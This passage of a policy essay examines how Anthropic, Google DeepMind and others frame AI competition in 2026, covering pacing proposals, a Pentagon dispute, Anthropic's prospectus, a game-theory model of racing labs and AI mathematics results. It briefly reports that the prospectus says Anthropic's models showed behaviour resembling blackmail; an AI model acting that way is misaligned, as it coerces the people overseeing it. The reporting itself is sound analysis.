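3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

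Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. In the essay, Amodei attributes the danger to competition between companies but limits his remedy because of competition between countries. He writes that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom", but that developers who don't build AI at all may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He argues that developers can gain time by coordinating, "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

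#### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and that its good practices attract talented staff, which puts pressure on competitors to match them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

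This is plausible, but Amodei names no company or practice, and recruits who pass on a message at their new employer's request aren't very reliable sources on why they took the job. The mechanism also works best for practices that help a company hire or sell. Slower development may please some recruits, but customers who want the best model will buy from a competitor. That may be why Amodei, after six years of relying on example, now wants coordination and legislation as well.

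Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI reasoned similarly in its 2018 Charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge to have influence. In both cases a safety mission gives the company a reason to do what a purely commercial company would do anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, those occasions are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than its argument for racing to the top is.

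#### How much can the United States afford to slow down?

The May paper and the September essay are consistent if the American lead is in computing power and would survive a slower pace of research. They seem to conflict because a country anxious not to squander a lead doesn't usually slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead would survive, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI systems take over more research, greater computing power increasingly means faster progress, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. It can also put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the military. On this view, a few months' difference in the quality of the best model matters much less.

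Parrack considers several ways this could go wrong. China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, but with a nine-to-one American lead, a group of companies with a ninth of the American total could match all of China. Export controls might also fail during a slowdown, which is a more serious worry because Trump has already loosened them. Amodei seems to share this worry. When he restated his third step in November, he wanted to combine talks with China on AI safety with "holding the line on export controls".

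Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects the plan from the other direction and praises Trump's instincts about the race. The objection that a slowdown would help China is strongest against a slowdown in America alone, and Amodei doesn't propose to continue one indefinitely without China. But his second step involves only democracies, and he says the steps may happen in any order, so his plan allows for a period in which American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't.

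Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why, if AI may escape human control, as Amodei warns, we should assume that the United States would still control the AI it had built. Amodei could answer that this is why he wants time for safety work. But if nobody can control the technology, a lead in it is worth very little, and taking risks to preserve that lead is harder to justify.

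### The Pentagon: national security first, with two exceptions

Anthropic had presented itself to the government as the developer most willing to put the country before sales. Testifying to the Senate for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". He said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within America's control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic had also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by owners based in China or other restricted regions. He said it was the only leading developer to have done so.

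Anthropic gave up revenue by turning away paying customers, though Chhabra's testimony doesn't make clear how much. The ban also has a commercial use. Anthropic says outsiders have tried to copy its models by sending them large numbers of systematic queries, and barring Chinese-owned customers makes this harder for some of its competitors.

Two months after the testimony, Anthropic refused the American military's request to use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The declaration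 treated an American company as a danger to national security.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

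#### Was the refusal a costly statement?

Anthropic lost the federal government as a customer, became involved in a lawsuit and was given a damaging label. Its prospectus told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic gave up more for a stated principle than most developers have. OpenAI, for example, gave up nothing when it promised to assist a rival project.

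However, the refusal did not visibly slow Anthropic's growth. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some customers and many prospective employees may have liked the company better for standing up to the Pentagon. But its executives couldn't have known in February that business would do so well, and they didn't back down after the president and the Pentagon retaliated. The refusal therefore seems to be good evidence that they care about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

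It is weaker evidence for what they believe about China. If winning means giving the American military every possible advantage, a patriotic company would have agreed to the Pentagon's terms. An official could reasonably ask how Anthropic can put national security first and then overrule the people responsible for it on lawful uses. Anthropic's documents suggest an answer. In the May paper it describes a contest between democracies and authoritarian regimes, and in the prospectus, Nolan reports, it warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states. On this view, domestic mass surveillance would defeat the purpose of winning. The refusal fits that version of the national frame, but not the one in which the country's interest is whatever its government decides.

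#### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which also gives the date of the order. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, a newsletter article about what the prospectus says on China, reports that the restrictions applied worldwide and that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers, including Americans. This was possibly because American export law can also cover foreign nationals inside the United States, so a company that can't tell which users are foreign nationals may have to switch a model off for everybody.

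The order may have been part of a wider policy rather than more punishment after the events of February. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare describes the policy as licensing in practice, even though the president's executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Anthropic had asked for tighter export limits on some model weights. Officials have since used the same kind of law to cut off Anthropic's customers from its models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic can't easily object when the government treats its models as a strategic asset, because it describes them that way itself. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the prospectus.

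### Investors: the prospectus of October 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, mentions the company's mission on its cover page. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

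Public shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to speed up even if they all wanted to. That removes one familiar excuse for racing, but the company faces other pressures. It has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though revenue has been growing very fast. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points out that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage quickly. If its models fell behind, Anthropic could lose customers and still owe those payments.

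#### Risks to humanity and risks to the business

Anthropic's section on risk factors is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

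They are probably both right, because they are making different comparisons. The warnings are extreme compared with those in other companies' filings, but mild compared with Amodei's own statements. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The filing's milder language counts against the charge of doom marketing, because a company that talked about catastrophe to make its products sound powerful would probably do so most eagerly with people about to buy shares.

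Investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, but they can hardly sue over one that it exaggerated, so lawyers include nearly every risk. The warnings in a prospectus are therefore rather weak evidence of what a company believes. Its description of how it expects to make money is more informative.

#### China as a business risk

The May paper presents export controls as a way to protect the democracies' lead, but the prospectus, as Zhou summarises it, also presents them as a problem for the company. Limits on chips sold to China have already changed how manufacturers allocate their supply, and further changes could affect what Anthropic pays for computing power. New American restrictions on dealings with China could also shrink its market. The prospectus describes a hacking group that used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 targets in 2025, and Anthropic believes with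 "high confidence" that the Chinese state supported the group. Zhou finds the tone distinctly adversarial and notes that only Anthropic vouches for this attribution.

These passages describe China as a source of lost sales, stolen technology and expensive chips, with little about the contest between political systems. Securities law calls for this focus on business risks, so the difference from the May paper doesn't show that Anthropic believes one description and only recites the other. The passages are even slight evidence that the company is sincere, since some of the policies it lists as risks are close to ones it has lobbied for.

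In one passage, Anthropic told investors that stricter AI rules in the West may let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster, which sounds more like the industry campaigns against regulation. A month later, Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. A person can support a law and admit that it has drawbacks. But Amodei presented coordinated pacing to the public as compatible with keeping the country's lead, while the company warned investors that regulation could help competitors elsewhere.

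#### Pacing and self-improving AI

| Subject | Amodei's essays | The prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Developers must slow down together; Anthropic starts alone with embedded evaluators | Embedded evaluators alone; the rest only if the whole industry joins (Mowshowitz's reading) |
| AI that improves itself | To be pursued "very carefully, if at all"; the law should set speed limits | The core of the business plan, without which Anthropic loses to rivals (Mowshowitz's reading) |
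| Regulation | Needed, and compatible with an American lead | May help competitors in less regulated regions (Zhou's summary) |
| China | Authoritarian states must not build AI first | A threat to sales, secrets and the supply of chips (Zhou's summary) |

Anthropic told the public and investors the same thing about slowing down, but it came much closer to contradicting itself on self-improving AI. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, agreed with Mowshowitz that Anthropic assures investors in the filing that rapid self-improvement is essential, partly because of competitors. In September Amodei had told the public that he wasn't sure anyone should pursue it at all.

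The company updated the filing on 2 November to add that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that brings extra safety rules. It also admits in the prospectus that it may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". This is a strong argument for outside evaluators and legal limits, and against letting a company set its own pace.

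The two positions are consistent if Amodei's support for a limit depends on others accepting it too. Anthropic would then pursue self-improving AI for as long as its competitors can, and would welcome a law that stopped every company. Governments likewise keep their missiles while they negotiate arms control, and may still want a treaty. But until such a law exists, Anthropic would run much the same research programme whether or not it sincerely wanted a limit.

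### Why one company might be unable to slow down alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a mathematical model of this situation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines three laboratories going through a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. It fixes the share *x* that goes to capability research and keeps to it. Its models' capability *F* then rises from 0 to 1 at the speed

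dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Here *K* is its total computing power, which doubles every six months. The factor φ(F) grows as models improve, because better models help with the research. Gan sets ε at one half, so a laboratory that quadruples its research computing only doubles its speed. The danger of a catastrophe at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

*h* is the danger of using a model of a given capability, *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, and *S* is safety knowledge, which grows with time. A slower laboratory spends more months exposed to each level of danger, but it knows more when it gets there. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds.

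A laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In a catastrophe all three laboratories lose everything, but each counts only its own loss. Under these conditions they race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

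Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the total danger over the whole period) by 0.083. If the laboratories were merely impatient and ignored the danger to each other, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. They refuse because a laboratory that waits a month is more likely to lose. If one adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, so it gives up some of its chance of winning and removes much less of the danger than a common rule would.

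The model is an illustration, and its most striking numbers are assumptions or follow closely from them:

- The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, the contest explains less of the gap.
- Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real developers race. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces it.
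- The laboratories care only about their own stakes. Harm to everyone else doesn't enter the calculation, so the common rule isn't necessarily the best one for society.
- Income from customers during the takeoff doesn't count either. In reality, a developer that does less research can use the chips to serve more customers, which is a reason to slow down that the model leaves out.

The common rule is also very strict. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that, for a takeoff of 69 months, the laboratories would have to cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to about 0.06 percent. Computing power grows so much over that time that they would still finish with more of it in research than they had at the start of the race. No developer has proposed anything like this, and Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting progress.

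The result doesn't depend on China. The three laboratories are companies, and competition between them is enough to make each one unwilling to slow down alone. Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI and Google is therefore enough to explain why it declines to do so. A separate argument, about China, is that even if all the American developers agree to slow down, they shouldn't slow so much that an authoritarian state overtakes them. People who hear only this national argument may conclude that nothing can be done without Beijing, but in Gan's model a rule binding the three companies removes most of the danger.

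The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that six American companies signed in September 2026. Gan also finds that its audits would not slow the race, because the Accord does not limit speed. Open publication would slow the race in principle. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But actual releases come late and leave things out. They also reach foreign competitors, which is Anthropic's reason for guarding its own weights.

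### The training delay of November 2026

In Part 2, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, slightly slowing the self-improvement described in the prospectus.

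This goes further than Mowshowitz understood from the prospectus a month earlier. Anthropic had gone public in between, on 19 November, with an offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A company that wanted only the money would have had even less reason to slow down after the offering, and the founders' votes had protected them from impatient shareholders all along. The cynical explanation, that Anthropic waited until it had the money before it slowed down, therefore seems weak.

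The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic may recover part of the cost by using the chips that a training run would have occupied for other work. It presumably has good uses for them, since it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead. The pause on releases may cost it more, because customers can switch to a competitor's newer model.

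Even so, the delay goes against Anthropic's interests, which the essays alone do not. If its executives believed none of what they wrote, they would have no obvious reason to hold back a model while competitors kept training. But the delay is too small a sacrifice to show that they would accept a large one.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks that is a poor reason to trust him with so much power.

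A slowdown that binds everyone suits the leader, because it can preserve a lead that the leader would lose by slowing down alone. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay, though they had less to gain from keeping the current ranking. In Gan's model, three identical laboratories would all do better under a common rule, so competitors can support one without being generous, though their support doesn't commit them to anything.

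Amodei is also arguing less for self-regulation than Karpf's question implies. He asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and in November he outlined a law. Calling for laws opens Anthropic to another complaint, which Amodei acknowledges in his first essay, that it is shaping the rules to suit itself ("regulatory capture"). Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, a much weaker law. In October 2026 a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, who wants strong safety rules, was not sure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that it was better than passing nothing.

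The leaked bill is the best evidence for this complaint, because Anthropic's competitors have also been asking for pre-emption. But if Anthropic took a public stand on safety to profit from regulation, that stand has been expensive. The company warns in its prospectus that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Unlike most risk factors, this one had partly come true before the company filed, since the federal government had already stopped buying its models and a court had found that officials were retaliating against it.

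## Google DeepMind and the 2026 mathematics results: competition described as science

Amodei describes AI as a contest both between companies and between political systems. Demis Hassabis more often describes it as a scientific project. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and ran it until August 2026. The scientific description is easier to test than the other two because scientists have fairly definite rules for competing. They publish their results, share their methods so that others can check and reuse them, and credit the people who did the work. An outsider can compare a company's conduct with those rules without knowing what its executives believe.

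### A research laboratory inside Google

DeepMind's founders used to say that they would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The company's present mission, to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", could belong to almost any developer, but Hassabis's own language has changed little. In a conversation for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, James Manyika, a senior Google executive, introduced him as someone who fundamentally thinks of himself as a scientist. Hassabis said that nothing was more thrilling than "discovering something new for the very first time". In November 2024, Hassabis and Manyika wrote of "a new golden age of discovery", and Hassabis used nearly the same phrase in a policy essay in July 2026.

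OpenAI named different rivals as its needs changed. Hassabis kept describing the competition as science while Google went from funding research to competing for chatbot users, which is some evidence that he believes it. The description was also useful throughout, because it attracted scientists who might otherwise have stayed at universities. Sifted quotes one person who remembers the premise of early DeepMind as "you'd only be researching".

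A scientist can be as competitive as a salesman. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, describes the classic criticism that Hassabis is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby also reports that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman secured a $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman to take DeepMind out of Google, and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let it go. Leaving would have meant giving up a very rich owner, so the founders evidently wanted something Google's money couldn't buy, perhaps scientific freedom or control over AGI.

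In August 2026 Google gave its AI science and its AI business different leaders on paper, but the person responsible for the product now also runs much of the research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory and report to Pichai. His job covers frontier research as well as the Gemini models and app. Pichai described Hassabis's new work under the heading "AGI and science". In his own memo, Hassabis used both the scientific and the business framing. He looked forward to an "age of discovery and wonder", and a few paragraphs later wrote, "As a business we are in an incredibly strong position."

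*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. They may well have been sympathetic to him, and there are less flattering explanations for his move, since Google was about six months behind the best models at coding. Still, he gave up daily control of a leading developer just when he thought AGI was close, so he is probably not interested mainly in market share.

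### International cooperation, starting with America

Hassabis has talked of setting up "an international CERN equivalent for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. In February 2025, after the United States and Britain had refused to sign a statement at an AI summit in Paris, he said that rules for AI had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing" (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He was more definite in January 2026, when he said that a pause in development by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" (quoted in the blog New Savanna, 2026). He wanted that agreement to allow a "rigorous scientific approach to the final steps to AGI".

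Six months later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a plan that the United States could start alone. It would create a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. At first, developers of the most capable models would voluntarily submit them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis hopes that shared international standards would follow.

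Hassabis seems to have changed his mind about how much agreement a slowdown needs. Perhaps he decided that a partial slowdown is better than none. Access to American customers would give the watchdog he proposes some influence over foreign developers, though not over those that sell mainly at home. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) puts American leadership in its headline, while Hassabis calls the body a starting point for international standards. Both descriptions are accurate, because a scientist who wants common rules still needs a government strong enough to impose them, and the United States is the obvious candidate since it hosts most of the developers.

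Google would have some influence over this body, because industry would provide most of the money and help write the first tests. But Google would also have to pass those tests, and Hassabis wants the body to develop its own tests that developers can't see in advance. A company that wanted a friendly regulator would be unlikely to ask for that.

The essay describes "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" but never names China. Hassabis does discuss China when interviewers ask. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in January he told CNBC that Chinese developers were months behind, not years. Neowin quotes him as doubting whether they could "innovate something new" on the scale of the transformer. His comparison thus focuses on the ability to invent, whereas Amodei compares supplies of chips.

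Hassabis and Amodei may nevertheless agree on policy. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a summary of their discussion at Davos, reports that both supported restricting sales of advanced chips to keep a strategic advantage and gain time for safety work. The summary may have attributed Amodei's view to both, since he is the well-known advocate of these controls. If the summary is accurate, Hassabis mostly describes the competition as science but supports one of the main policies of those who describe it as a contest between countries.

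### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025. Manyika and Hassabis gave the reasons in a company blog post, *Responsible AI* (2025). They wrote that AI had grown from a research topic into a technology in general use, and that there was now a global competition to lead in it. They believed that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. Google still promised to respect international law and human rights.

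Ten days later Axios published the interview in which Hassabis warned about nations competing. He can regret such a contest and want the democracies to win it without contradicting himself. But describing competition as science gives no reason to drop a promise about weapons, and when Google needed a reason, he and Manyika gave a national one. They didn't mention the commercial reason, that armies and intelligence agencies buy a lot of computing and the pledge limited what Google could sell them. A month later Google asked the White House for faster approval of cloud suppliers to the government.

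### Publishing less, and later

DeepMind's papers used to be the best support for its claim to be doing science. In 2022 it produced 12 percent of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures in Sifted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors benefiting from them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts this report, which also found that researchers struggled most to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

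Google published the transformer and OpenAI then used it, so a six-month embargo is understandable. Many journals take longer than that to review a paper, so the delay alone doesn't make DeepMind unscientific. Holding back work on a product's weaknesses is worse, because other researchers depend on a laboratory to report its unfavorable results. The reported motive was competition, though a developer might also withhold a dangerous method for safety.

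DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems in mathematics. According to Scientific American, more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Peer review explains part of that delay, but Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, also blames secrecy: "we retreat behind closed doors because there is now a lot of commercial interest".

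A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The company still does scientific research, though. In the year to July 2026 it reassigned most of the original researchers behind AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein structures that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Some moved to Gemini and others to enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where researchers work, finds DeepMind gaining ground in machine learning for science.

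Meta had a comparable dispute. Yann LeCun, who founded its research laboratory, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. Meta had by then put Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work and was concentrating on large language models, which LeCun had argued for years would not lead to human-level intelligence. He wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. The dispute was both a conflict between long-term research and products and a scientific disagreement about which approach works. LeCun remained in business, choosing to do his research at a company and saying that Meta would be its partner.

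### The contest in mathematics

AI developers have practical reasons to compete in mathematics, although the competition looks purely scientific because nobody can sell a theorem. Proving a famous theorem is excellent advertising. Mathematics is also useful for training, because a computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a developer can generate problems and proofs in enormous numbers and train its models on the results. Many people also expect skill at proofs to carry over to other reasoning. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies increasingly see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as "the key to general intelligence".

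In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) lists what followed over the summer: two results in cryptanalysis from Anthropic, ten new mathematical results from OpenAI, and an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

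According to Futurism, OpenAI had promoted one of its earlier results as the first in which an AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem" central to its field. OpenAI stressed that its model had worked alone, which a customer or investor would want to know, whereas a mathematician announcing a proof would normally stress the theorem or the idea behind it.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's solutions in 2024. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI companies were racing to solve the most famous open problems in mathematics to show what their models could do.

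### What mathematicians objected to

Three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint statement. Tao posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and explained that it grew out of a week of discussion, with no time for wider consultation. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

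第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) sets out the medallists' reasoning for Chinese business readers. They argue that solving a famous problem is valuable because it usually requires a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss the idea and simplify it until students can learn it, and decades later it may become a common tool. Solutions are therefore a proxy for understanding, and a company that produces them as fast as possible can score very well on that proxy while adding little understanding. It may also leave students with fewer problems on which to learn research. The medallists also complain that companies announce some solutions in a hurry, before anyone has written them up properly, extracted the new methods or cited earlier work. They say this has caused serious problems of attribution and plagiarism.

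Terence Tao wrote that week that companies were "increasingly focused on the race" to build powerful, autonomous AI whatever its value to society. He is hard to dismiss as an opponent of AI because, as Howlett points out, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) had stated that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans" and that nobody should give them to automated systems. It calls for peer review of results, with press releases and blog posts only in a supporting role, and criticises companies for seeking publicity "on market timelines". It asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and to let employees speak openly about corporate policies.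 The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

### Did the companies compete as scientists?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published results over the summer, so they met the first requirement at least in part. But Alper and colleagues complain that companies often announce results in press releases or blog posts, without a paper or the other information mathematicians need to evaluate them. A company that does this gets publicity before anyone can judge the result.

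Software can do part of the referees' work by checking that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Alper and colleagues also warn that AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, which put growing pressure on reviewers. A company that announces results quickly leaves much of this checking to other people.

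Companies find it harder to share methods than to publish results. By the Leiden standard, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. A proof found by a commercial model can meet that standard, but other researchers can't learn from it how the developer built the model. DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a journal. Mathematicians have long worked in secret too. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years and told almost no one, but he wasn't selling what he kept to himself. A company that sells its model can give away the theorem because the commercial value is in the method.

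Outsiders can't judge the method without also knowing about its failures. A company's list of solved problems doesn't show how many others its model tried. A challenge with a fixed set of questions gives a better picture of the failures. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level problems, according to Quanta Magazine. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis and not only finished results.

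OpenAI's announcement that its model had worked autonomously fits badly with the Leiden rule on credit. Alper and colleagues complain that such publicity exaggerates the importance of the tools and undervalues the human work that made them possible. But the rule may not be right in every case, because if no person found the argument, a paper signed only by people would mislead readers about where it came from. The rule is stronger on responsibility, since a model can't answer for an error or a missing citation. A paper could name the model as the source of the argument and a person as responsible for it. Crediting the model also advertises the product, which gives a company a reason to play down what people contributed.

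The companies' best defence is that a correct proof contributes to mathematics even if someone produced it to impress investors. Human mathematicians also work for prizes and promotion. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in his reply to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what understanding is. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen writes that it may "take a village" to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this need not be a fault.

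Nguyen and the medallists disagree mainly about whether there will be enough mathematicians with the time and interest to study AI proofs. Nguyen assumes there will be, while the medallists fear that the flood of results will remove the reasons to train them. Neither side can know yet. Some mathematicians are already leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and mathematical start-ups, according to Quanta Magazine. They could still do the interpreting Nguyen has in mind, but they will probably train fewer students.

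Mathematicians are less willing to support what developers ask for in the name of science. In its submission on the Action Plan, Google defended training on copyrighted works on the grounds that it makes scientific advances possible. Alper and colleagues want publishing agreements that let mathematicians keep their work out of training data, and say that nobody should use that work without consent.

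## Chinese developers and Mistral: national descriptions outside the United States

American developers described their competition as one between countries most often when they wanted something from Washington. If such descriptions simply follow state support, Chinese developers should talk more about China as the state gives them more, and a European developer should talk about Europe once European governments begin to fund it or buy from it. DeepSeek is the best Chinese test of this. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave long interviews in 2023 and 2024, when his own hedge fund was paying for everything. A leaked transcript purports to record what he told investors in 2026, when a state fund was investing in the company.

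### Liang Wenfeng's interviews of 2023 and 2024

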